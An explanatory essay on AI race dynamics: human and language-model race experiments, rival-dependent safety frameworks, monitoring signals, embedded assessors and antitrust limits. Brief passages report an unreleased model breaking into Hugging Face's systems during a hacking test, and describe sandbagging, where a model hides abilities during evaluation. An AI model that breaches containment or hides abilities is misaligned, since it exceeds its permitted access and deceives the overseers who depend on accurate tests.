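In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of this race online. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a website for recruiting research volunteers. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Participants earned £2 plus a performance bonus of up to £5.

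Each participant played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Participants also earned points, each worth 2p.

| Points earned in a round | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth round on it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each. A winner who had been unsafe could then suffer a setback and lose everything, including the prize, but losers faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

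After each round, players saw their own and their rival's choice, points, progress and accumulated risk. They therefore learned their rival's safety choice with certainty and at no cost, and could respond to it in the next round.

The next table gives a player's expected total points if both players stick to one choice throughout. The last column shows how often participants actually chose to be unsafe from the second round on.

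| Maximum risk | Both safe | Only this player unsafe | Only the rival unsafe | Both unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 10 percent, being unsafe was better whatever the rival did. At 60 and 90 percent, players who had to stick to one choice would be in an assurance game, where each wants to match the other. But mutual safety was fragile even when the stated risk was very high, because players could change their choice every round, and a single unsafe round against a rival who was always safe was enough to win the prize by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that round would carry a setback risk of only 10 percent.

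Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected more safe choices at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but found practically no difference. They also expected people's appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to be related to how often they made unsafe choices, but it was not.

They added the 10 percent version later, after seeing that many people started out unsafe and then responded to their rival. Participants in this version were unsafe more often, but the comparison is less reliable because the groups differed in other ways. For example, about 69 percent of its participants were South African, compared with 23 percent in the version with a maximum risk of 60 percent. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

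### What players did after seeing an unsafe rival

The evidence that players respond to each other comes from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han chose after their planned tests had failed, so it needs confirming in a new experiment. Most clearly, people were more likely to be unsafe if their rival had just been unsafe. In one version of the analysis, the odds were about 2.4 times as high, so someone with a 50 percent chance of being unsafe after a rival's safe move would have a 70 percent chance after an unsafe one.

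Another analysis allows for a general tendency to be unsafe that differs between pairs, and it gives a smaller effect. The same person's chance would rise only to 57 percent, and the result narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. This analysis may understate how much people respond to their partners. Partners were strangers matched at random, so a tendency they shared could have come from reacting to each other in earlier rounds.

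The paper's title refers to falling behind, but the evidence about that is weaker. In the most detailed analysis, when both players had just been safe, a player who was a step further ahead was less likely to be unsafe, but this effect was barely significant. When a player had just been unsafe against a safe rival, players who were further ahead were slightly more likely to be unsafe. A simpler analysis that averages over these situations also shows a slight tendency for players who were further ahead to be more unsafe.

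People who made an unsafe choice in the first round were somewhat more likely to make unsafe choices later. They made that first choice before they knew anything about their rival, so some of the persistence probably reflects differences between people.

To interpret these patterns, Fernández Domingos and Han modelled a population with the three strategies from the earlier model and one more, which starts unsafe and then copies the rival. When players reliably imitate success, the model predicts that almost everybody is unsafe at a maximum risk of 10 or 60 percent and almost nobody is at 90 percent. The participants showed no such sharp change between 60 and 90 percent, and the model fits their behaviour best when imitation is weak and random changes of strategy are common. This mismatch is a reason to be careful with exact equilibrium predictions, including those for paid monitoring.

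### The same race played by language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, ran the same race with language models at the same three levels of risk. The main analysis compared 340 sequences of play from people with 60 from each of seven models, each of which played against copies of itself.

To see what the choices depended on, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict each group's next move from five facts about the race. The last column shows how much of the prediction came from the rival's previous choice.

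| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Weight on the rival's previous choice |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56% | 48% |
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 34% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano made unsafe choices about as often as people did, but its choices had little to do with what its rival had just done. A firm could therefore know how often a rival acts unsafely and still not know whether its own restraint would change the rival's behaviour.

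The weights suggest that Claude Opus 5 responds strongly to its rival, but its rival was a copy of the same model, and both were unsafe in nearly every round at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. The rival's previous choice therefore mostly reflected the level of risk. For people, the statistical model predicted the next move only slightly better than chance, so the 48 percent is a large share of a weak prediction.

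Individual people also differed from each other much more than runs of the same model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences into eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three mostly safe patterns. Nearly all the sequences from the two Claude models fell into two patterns, both starting with a safe round by each player.

Changing the prompt's description of a company's executive from the most cautious to the most willing to take risks raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the language model. People's risk appetite in the gambling task, by contrast, was almost unrelated to how they played. A language model's behaviour in this game may therefore be better evidence of how its prompt affects it than of how competitors respond to each other.

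It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. The researchers tested comprehension in a small model outside the main comparison, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent of those that required updating the state of the race after a move.

Races with three, four and five players used only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of players, as one would expect it to from the model of Han and colleagues, but the payoffs and the length of the prompt also changed as players were added.

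With no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. With the boldest descriptions, the pattern reversed, to 63 percent when leading and 50 percent when last. This is probably because unsafe moves are faster, so players who often make them tend to end up in front.

### How much carries over to companies

These experiments support one assumption behind costly monitoring, that many people adjust their own safety choices to what they see a rival do. But because every player always saw the rival's choices, the results can't show whether seeing them made the races safer. Copying can spread unsafe choices as well as safe ones, and more than half of people's choices were unsafe.

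Players also got unusually good information, a correct yes or no after every round. A company that got a vaguer answer several months late would have less to respond to.

The setback in the experiment affected only the player who had been unsafe, so participants had reason to fear a rival's carelessness only because it might make them lose. Companies that also fear a shared catastrophe might respond differently, for example by slowing down to avoid adding to the danger. Company decisions also involve managers, boards and lawyers, and the stakes are far higher than the experiment's £2 prize.

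### Whether people pay to look

Some experiments outside AI let players choose whether to see another player's move. In *Should transparency be (in-)transparent?*, Drouvelis, Jarke-Neuert and Lohse (2021) had pairs play a prisoner's dilemma 15 times, with one player moving first. The second player could see that move before responding, at no charge, and did so about 80 percent of the time. Cooperation seemed somewhat higher when the first player found out afterwards whether the second had looked, since people who planned to return cooperation were more likely to look. A rival's request for information about a firm's safety may likewise be a sign that the rival would return cooperation.

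Goeschl and Jarke (2014), in *Trust, but verify?*, added a fee for checking on a partner. In their experiment, 152 people played a 12-round game in which one player decided whether to trust another. In some versions, the first player also had to choose whether to find out if the other had honoured that trust. When checking was free, players always checked. When it cost a third of what they gained from a round of well-placed trust, they checked about half the time, mostly in the early rounds. They still trusted their partners just as much, and the two players' combined earnings were no lower.

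This suggests that a moderate fee does not necessarily destroy cooperation, but players looked only after deciding whether to trust, so what they saw could affect only later rounds. A firm that monitors its rival before choosing its own safety level can respond immediately.

People may also dislike buying partial information. In *Self-governance in noisy social dilemmas* (Nicklisch, Putterman and Thöni, 2017), most participants paid a modest amount for better information about what others had done, but almost nobody bought a cheaper partial improvement. If developers behaved similarly, few would buy a cheap but unreliable safety report.

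### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have run an AI race experiment in which players must pay to see a rival's safety choice. The simplest version would add this option to the basic two-firm game. Players would face a new rival each round so that they couldn't rely on past experience of each other. Some groups would have no way to see the rival's choice, some could see it for free, and the price would vary across the remaining groups.

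Morgan and Várdy's laboratory experiment suggests that a first mover keeps its advantage when looking is cheap. The new experiment would test a less intuitive prediction: in the trusting equilibrium, raising the price of looking makes the watched player less safe, but the other player still looks a third of the time. If players treated information like an ordinary purchase, they would look less often as the price rose. If safety rose with the price, that would point to the suspicious equilibrium.

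A small experiment could easily miss a change in how often players check their rivals' safety choices, and so seem to confirm the theory's prediction of no change. Researchers would need about 170 independent observations at each price to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the checking rate from 33 to 20 percent.

Experimenters could also raise the watched player's payoff for exploiting a trusting rival. In theory, the rival should then look more often, and the watched player's safety should not change. Most people would probably expect the watched player to become less safe, so this would be a demanding test of the theory.

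To test paid monitoring with Fernández Domingos and Han's race, researchers would have to hide each player's choice, points and risk, and add some luck to the progress. Otherwise, players could recognize an unsafe move from the points and risk on the screen or from the extra half step of progress it gives. With these changes, a player who had fallen behind would have to pay to find out whether the rival had made unsafe moves or been lucky. If players who learned that the rival was safe still became unsafe to catch up, monitoring safety would do little to slow a race driven by the fear of falling behind.

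## What developers can observe about one another's safety in 2026

Unlike the players in the race experiments, an AI company can judge its rivals' safety only from what they write about themselves, how their released products behave and a few outside reports. Several of the largest companies have nevertheless adopted rules that depend on how careful their competitors are.

### Rules that depend on a rival's safeguards

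These rules appear in *safety frameworks*, the documents in which companies set out what safeguards they will apply as their models become more capable. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". This wording may not last, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

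Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar provision for models that outsiders could misuse. In deciding whether the risk of releasing such a model is acceptable, Google considers what other public models can do. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google writes that "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". Google may also accept security that matches what others apply to comparable models. For models with dangerous abilities in AI research, it still compares its security with others' but does not list rivals' safeguards among its reasons for release.

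Anthropic used to have a clause like OpenAI's. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July instead lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever others do, and separately makes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone. The company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in London, noted in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the change dropped an earlier commitment to pause but did not lower any existing safeguards.

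An appendix adds three promises that depend on competitors. A "highly capable" model here is roughly one that could replace Anthropic's research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| What Anthropic needs evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay as long as it takes to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, while its lead lasts |
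| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of that kind | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's second promise differ in what happens when a company learns nothing about its rivals. OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival is careless, much like the watching firm in the trusting equilibrium. Anthropic's promise takes effect only if there is strong evidence that its rivals are careful, which is closer to the suspicious equilibrium. It resembles that equilibrium only partly, because Anthropic keeps its own plan with or without such evidence and writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other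 circumstances too.

Still, the two rules require different information. A leak about one careless rival might satisfy OpenAI's clause, while Anthropic would need something like a convincing audit of every relevant competitor. If there were five such competitors, all careful, and each independently had an 80 percent chance of being able to prove its care, the chance that all five could do so would be 33 percent.

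Anthropic acknowledges that in many cases "we will not have enough information" to tell whether one of the three situations applies, and that it will have to use its judgement. It hopes other developers will invest in showing how careful they are.

### What a company would have to know

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI paper by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), examined such rules. Of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025, at least six referred to their competitors' models in this way, openly or by implication. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so, as did Meta, Microsoft and Amazon in vaguer terms.

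Before a company lowers its safeguards, it has to decide that a rival's model is dangerously capable, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own would add little to the total risk. The frameworks don't include a method for deciding any of these things.

Companies find it hard to judge the safety of their own models, and a competitor would have much less evidence. Williams and colleagues point out that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in 2025, it hadn't yet established whether the model needed them. Anthropic (2026) concluded that a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

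A rival's safeguards are harder still to assess. Williams and colleagues note that companies keep some of them secret, and that testing a model doesn't reveal everything its developer did before release. Two companies can also get equal protection from different methods. An outsider is therefore likely to overlook some safeguards. Competitive pressure encourages the same mistake, since a company that thinks its rival is careless has an excuse to spend less on safety. In the two-firm game, wrongly judging a rival careless did more damage than failing to notice real carelessness.

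Whether following a careless rival adds to the total risk depends on the kind of harm. It adds no risk of misuse only if criminals know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. Harm from accidents, such as bad medical advice, grows with the number of people using poorly protected models. If one poorly controlled model has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is almost 2 percent, even if they don't help each other.

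Williams and colleagues also argue that safety standards could erode even if every comparison were accurate. One careless developer could set the standard for everyone, or many small reductions could add up unnoticed.

Slightly underestimating a rival's safeguards would speed up the decline in safeguards. Suppose two companies start with safeguards at a level of 100 and take turns reviewing each other. At each review, the reviewing company lowers its safeguards to match its estimate of the other's, which is 5 percent too low. After ten reviews the level is about 60, although each company thought it was only matching its rival. OpenAI's rule of staying above the other developer would prevent this if the extra margin were larger than the usual error, but Google's wording includes no such margin.

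Comparison with competitors can also raise safety standards. European transport regulators use a principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the best existing one, which prevents comparisons from lowering the standard. Anthropic's third promise is a weaker version of this principle. It is also the easiest of the three promises to apply, because it requires evidence about only one safeguard at one company.

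Anthropic has added some protection against misjudging rivals in ways that suit it. If it judges that AI poses a high risk across the industry and partly justifies going ahead by comparing itself with competitors, it must publish what it knows about their capabilities and safeguards and how this affected its decision. A rival that thought it had been misjudged could then correct the record. If the comparison plays a major role, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the decision.

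The law may also discourage companies from using these clauses. Williams and colleagues suggest that a company could find it harder to defend itself in court if it recognises a danger, introduces safeguards and later weakens them in response to a competitor, because it could no longer call the danger unforeseeable.

### The signals that exist

A company that wanted to apply one of these rules would have to piece together evidence from several places.

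| Signal | Cost to a rival | Spending or results | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Time to read it | Neither, since it is a plan | The company can change it or read it loosely |
| System card or risk report | Time from specialists | Mostly results | The company picks the tests and removes sensitive details |
| Tests of a released model | Usage fees and staff time | Results | They miss unreleased models and some safeguards |
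| Safety staffing | Little, through news and hiring | Spending | Staff may have moved to another team |
| Delays and computing power | Nothing, if announced | Spending | A delay may have other causes |
| A public accident | Nothing | Results | Careless companies may be lucky or fail to notice |
| Outside assessor's report | Little to read, but access is costly to arrange | Mostly results | The company may redact or delay it |

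No developer appears to have published what it spends on studying its rivals, so these cost estimates are rough. Most of the signals are cheap to collect, but working out what they mean probably costs more.

Even published safety frameworks take effort to monitor. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between late February and early July 2026, most with small changes, and a rival would have had to read each one to know which commitments still applied. Some companies also have more than one framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union, while its older *Preparedness Framework* also covers practices that go beyond the law. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports a complaint by a critic, Nathan Calvin, that Anthropic's legal compliance framework is weaker than its main voluntary policy and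 sets no binding limits on using models inside the company. A rival might therefore underestimate the company's care if it read only the legal document, or overestimate what the company is required to do if it read only the voluntary policy.

System cards, which describe a model's tests and limitations, usually come out with the model. Anthropic's risk reports cover more but appear only every three to six months, and each describes the company as of a date up to 30 days before publication. A change just after that date could therefore stay out of the reports for about seven months. However, if Anthropic decides that a model used inside the company could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those already analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. This shortens how long a lead can stay hidden, though Anthropic itself decides when the 30 days begin.

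The public version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of safety goals, omits details that might help competitors or attackers, while employees see the full version. Anthropic also grades its own progress. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026, nearly three months early, the company met a goal for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. The test compared an automated system with the combined efforts of outside bug bounty participants. This gives rivals a result rather than a budget, but they have to rely on Anthropic's account of the comparison.

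Companies sometimes publish their failures too. After the first year of its policy, Anthropic listed four lapses, including a set of tests that it finished three days late. Such admissions are only mildly reassuring, because even a less honest company would have little reason to hide lapses this minor.

### What rivals learned about OpenAI in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, during a test of its hacking abilities, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rival can learn a lot from the signals that followed without spending money on monitoring, but it may not be able to conclude much from them.

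eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of *reinforcement learning*, a form of training by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI said it had held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

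Over the same weeks, the *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remained. A competitor would have thought OpenAI was becoming more careful if it followed computing power, but might have thought the opposite if it followed staffing.

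The pause is probably the strongest of these signals, because OpenAI lost time in a close race. The 20 percent figure is harder to use without knowing what it is a percentage of. The dispute over the team shows that staffing is a weak signal to outsiders, since a company can break up a safety team and move the same people and work elsewhere in the company. A resignation can be more informative if the person explains it. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, left in 2024 saying that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products".

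The break-in showed that OpenAI's containment had failed, which no budget figure would have revealed. But a competitor with no known accident may have been luckier, or may not have been looking for accidents. If rivals treat every disclosed accident as proof of carelessness, they give each other a reason to hide their own.

Even OpenAI's own assessment of a model changed within two weeks. On August 18 the company announced that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that by September 1 further tests had convinced the company that Astra had reached that level. A rival that had based its safeguards on the first announcement would then have needed to reconsider them.

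### Testing a rival's model

Rivals can also test each other's products directly. OpenAI and Anthropic did this together in 2025, but only with models that were already public. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suspects they may have avoided unreleased models for fear of attracting competition regulators' attention.

A developer can also prepare a released model for testing more easily than any other model. Developers make most of their safety decisions about a model before they sell it, so a rival's test comes too late to affect that release and can mainly inform the rival's own next one. The Hugging Face break-in shows that a model can also do damage before its release.

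A model may distort test results by behaving differently in a test than it would in real use, for example by hiding an ability. OpenAI's framework lists this behavior, called "sandbagging", as a subject for research. The developer can look for it by examining the model's inner workings and training history, which an ordinary customer can't access.

Companies also have some private channels. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes an information-sharing agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but notes that very few details about how it works are public. In September 2026, OpenAI executive Chris Lehane said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working together on a safety framework for several weeks, but he gave no details, according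 to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). The companies may therefore know considerably more about each other than the public does.

### What the law requires developers to reveal

Governments have begun to require some of this information. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
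| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 |
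| White House accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026 |

The New York law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A company of that size could easily pay the fine, so the law's effect may depend more on publicity than on the fine. The Illinois law is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to the White House deadline. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they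 know exactly what the auditors should check.

The published frameworks are the part of these laws that competitors can see most easily, but they are the least informative because they describe plans. Incident reports cover results but go to state officials, so rivals benefit only if the officials share what they learn. Whistleblower protections make leaks about serious carelessness more likely.

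An annual audit would mostly describe a company's habits, because developers release new models more often than the two to four times a year that Anthropic expects to publish risk reports. In the two-firm game, knowing how often a rival tests its models properly was much less useful than knowing whether it had properly tested the model in question.

The state laws may not last in their present form. Calvin has criticized a draft federal bill from Anthropic that would override significant parts of state law, thezvi reports. According to InfoCom, OpenAI was reportedly supporting two other proposals in September. One would require developers to submit new models to independent evaluators, and the other, still in preparation, would let the commerce secretary test models before release. Tests before release would be much more useful than a yearly audit to a firm monitoring its rivals, provided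 it could see the results.

### Assessors inside the companies

Some outside evaluators now see far more of a developer's work than a competitor could. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

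In November, METR concluded that the August risk report from Anthropic, its host, had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In a separate assessment that month, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI's help with research.

This finding concerns capability and doesn't show that Anthropic neglected safety. But Anthropic defines a highly capable model partly by how much AI accelerates progress, and its first two promises about competitors apply only to such models. A rival that relied on the August report could have thought those promises were further from taking effect than they were. A few days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in an investor filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, based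 on what it expected from future models.

METR's correction came about three months after the risk report. A late correction is much better than none, but rivals might have made important decisions in the meantime.

Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Competitors therefore got METR's conclusion without most of the reasons for it. This arrangement resembles the filter Daley proposed for agreements between states, and it requires readers to trust the inspector, in this case METR.

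Under Anthropic's policy, outsiders who formally review a risk report also comment on its redactions, including whether any hidden passage matters to their disagreements with the company. This partly makes up for the redactions, because a competitor can learn that something important is missing without learning what it is. The policy requires a formal review only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that a reader couldn't judge the conclusions, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for one. Reviewers must keep details such as a model's cost and size confidential. Their reports should therefore be more useful for judging results than spending, and the economics of first movers suggests that results are the better evidence.

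Because METR works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, it could compare them by the same standards without showing either company the other's secrets, if its agreements allow this. But with a single assessor, a mistake in its methods could affect its judgement of both companies in the same way.

### Whether the watchers do their job

If developers rely on auditors instead of watching each other, their safety will depend partly on how good the auditors are. *Both eyes open* models this. In the model, governments license private regulators, and every AI company has to use one. A regulator can invest in good vetting, at a cost of 1, or do poor vetting, which costs nothing and catches no unsafe companies. Companies see which kind of regulator they have before choosing whether to be safe. A regulator that catches an unsafe company forces it to slow down, which may make it lose the race.

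Vetting changes a company's behaviour only if it catches enough offenders. In a simplified model, suppose an unsafe company loses to a safe one if the regulator catches it and wins otherwise, while two safe companies each win half the time. If the regulator catches 40 percent of offenders, an unsafe company still beats a safe rival 60 percent of the time, so vetting costs money without changing behaviour. Safety becomes the better choice only when the regulator catches more than 50 percent of offenders.

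Regulators also need a reason to invest in vetting. The paper warns against paying them a bounty for each unsafe company they catch. If good vetting makes companies behave safely, a regulator that vets well catches nobody, earns no bounties and loses the 1 unit it invested. Regulators therefore stop investing, and the companies notice and become unsafe. The same problem ruled out constant monitoring in the two-firm game.

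The paper recommends "vigilant incentives", under which the government pays regulators unless it finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have detected. This works only if the payment is large enough and the government can discover failures. Suppose it pays 3 for each company and discovers half of all failures. A good regulator with a safe company keeps 2 after spending 1 on vetting, while a poor one with an unsafe company gets 1.5 on average, so good vetting is more profitable. At a payment of 1.5, the good regulator would keep only 0.5 and the poor one would get 0.75. Very generous payments, however, encourage regulators to slow companies down even when the risk is low.

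Auditors hired by AI companies have neither kind of incentive. They have some reason to please their customers, and what they miss may go undiscovered until an accident happens. To address this, Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or who depend entirely on it and similar companies for their success. Public reviews of the auditors' work, or penalties for failures they should have noticed, would come closer to the recommendation drawn from the model.

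### When a shared report can replace a private look

A good public report would remove most of the reason for rivals to investigate each other. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a firm is safe with probability 0.75 and that seeing its choice is therefore worth 0.5 to a rival. If everyone first gets a free report that is right 90 percent of the time, checking privately is worth only about 0.07 after a favourable report and 0.25 after an unfavourable one. If checking costs 0.2, a rival would accept a favourable report and check an unfavourable one, which would catch false alarms.

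An assessor inside the monitored firm also keeps working when the firm is nearly always careful, whereas a rival paying for its own monitoring would be tempted to stop. With the assessor in place, competing firms no longer wait for each other to buy the report.

A report on a developer's safety can replace rivals' private monitoring only if it covers the system in question and arrives before those rivals have to act. Embedded assessors could therefore replace much of the private monitoring between the companies that have them, if requests for delay are rare and short. Annual audits and published frameworks probably can't, but they may help a company decide which rival to look at more closely.

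Reports would also have to be comparable. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* says that in September 2026 OpenAI called for international standards that define high-quality evidence and set baselines for safeguards. Without such standards, two auditors could both call a company's safeguards adequate and mean different things. A single leading developer without a credible assessor could also leave Anthropic's second promise without effect, however well the others report.

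### How far competition law allows rivals to share

Companies could learn more about one another's safety by sharing information directly, but American competition law makes them cautious. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal, and judge most others by weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. Felstead argues that most joint safety work would probably survive a legal challenge, but that uncertainty alone can deter companies. A joint pause is the hardest to defend, because a court could see it as an agreement to restrict output.

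On September 18, 2026, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported that the subscribers treated public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development as evidence of an illegal agreement. Whatever the courts decide, the lawsuit complicates the theory of commitment, because the plaintiffs object to the kind of public statement a developer would make to get its rivals to slow down too.

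Companies disagree about whether they need an antitrust exemption. InfoCom reports that Amodei has proposed that the American government consider one for cooperation on safety, while Lehane thinks it unnecessary. Felstead describes several options. Congress could extend a law that treats joint research more leniently, though it currently excludes agreements to restrict output. Congress could also copy a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. It would be quicker for the competition authorities to replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024, or to give an opinion on a particular plan before companies carry it out.

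Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, objects that the leading laboratories' calls for stricter safety could help them keep their lead by letting them write the rules for everybody else. Monitoring could also help companies collude. Companies that secretly agree to limit output need to check that nobody is cheating, and they could use the same information that would let developers verify a safety pause. An antitrust exemption broad enough to let developers exchange detailed reports on their training runs and release dates could therefore protect an ordinary cartel. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November 2026 opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance.

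Monitoring seems to need less legal protection than pausing does. The Sherman Act's prohibition applies to agreements, and a company acts alone when it publishes its own results, or when it reads its rivals' reports, tests their public models and then changes its own safeguards. Direct exchanges about unreleased models are legally riskier, but an independent assessor can make some of them unnecessary by reporting on safety while withholding release dates and technical details. Clear official guidance would probably be enough to protect that reporting. An agreement to slow down together is harder to fit within existing law, so the case for a narrow exemption is strongest there.
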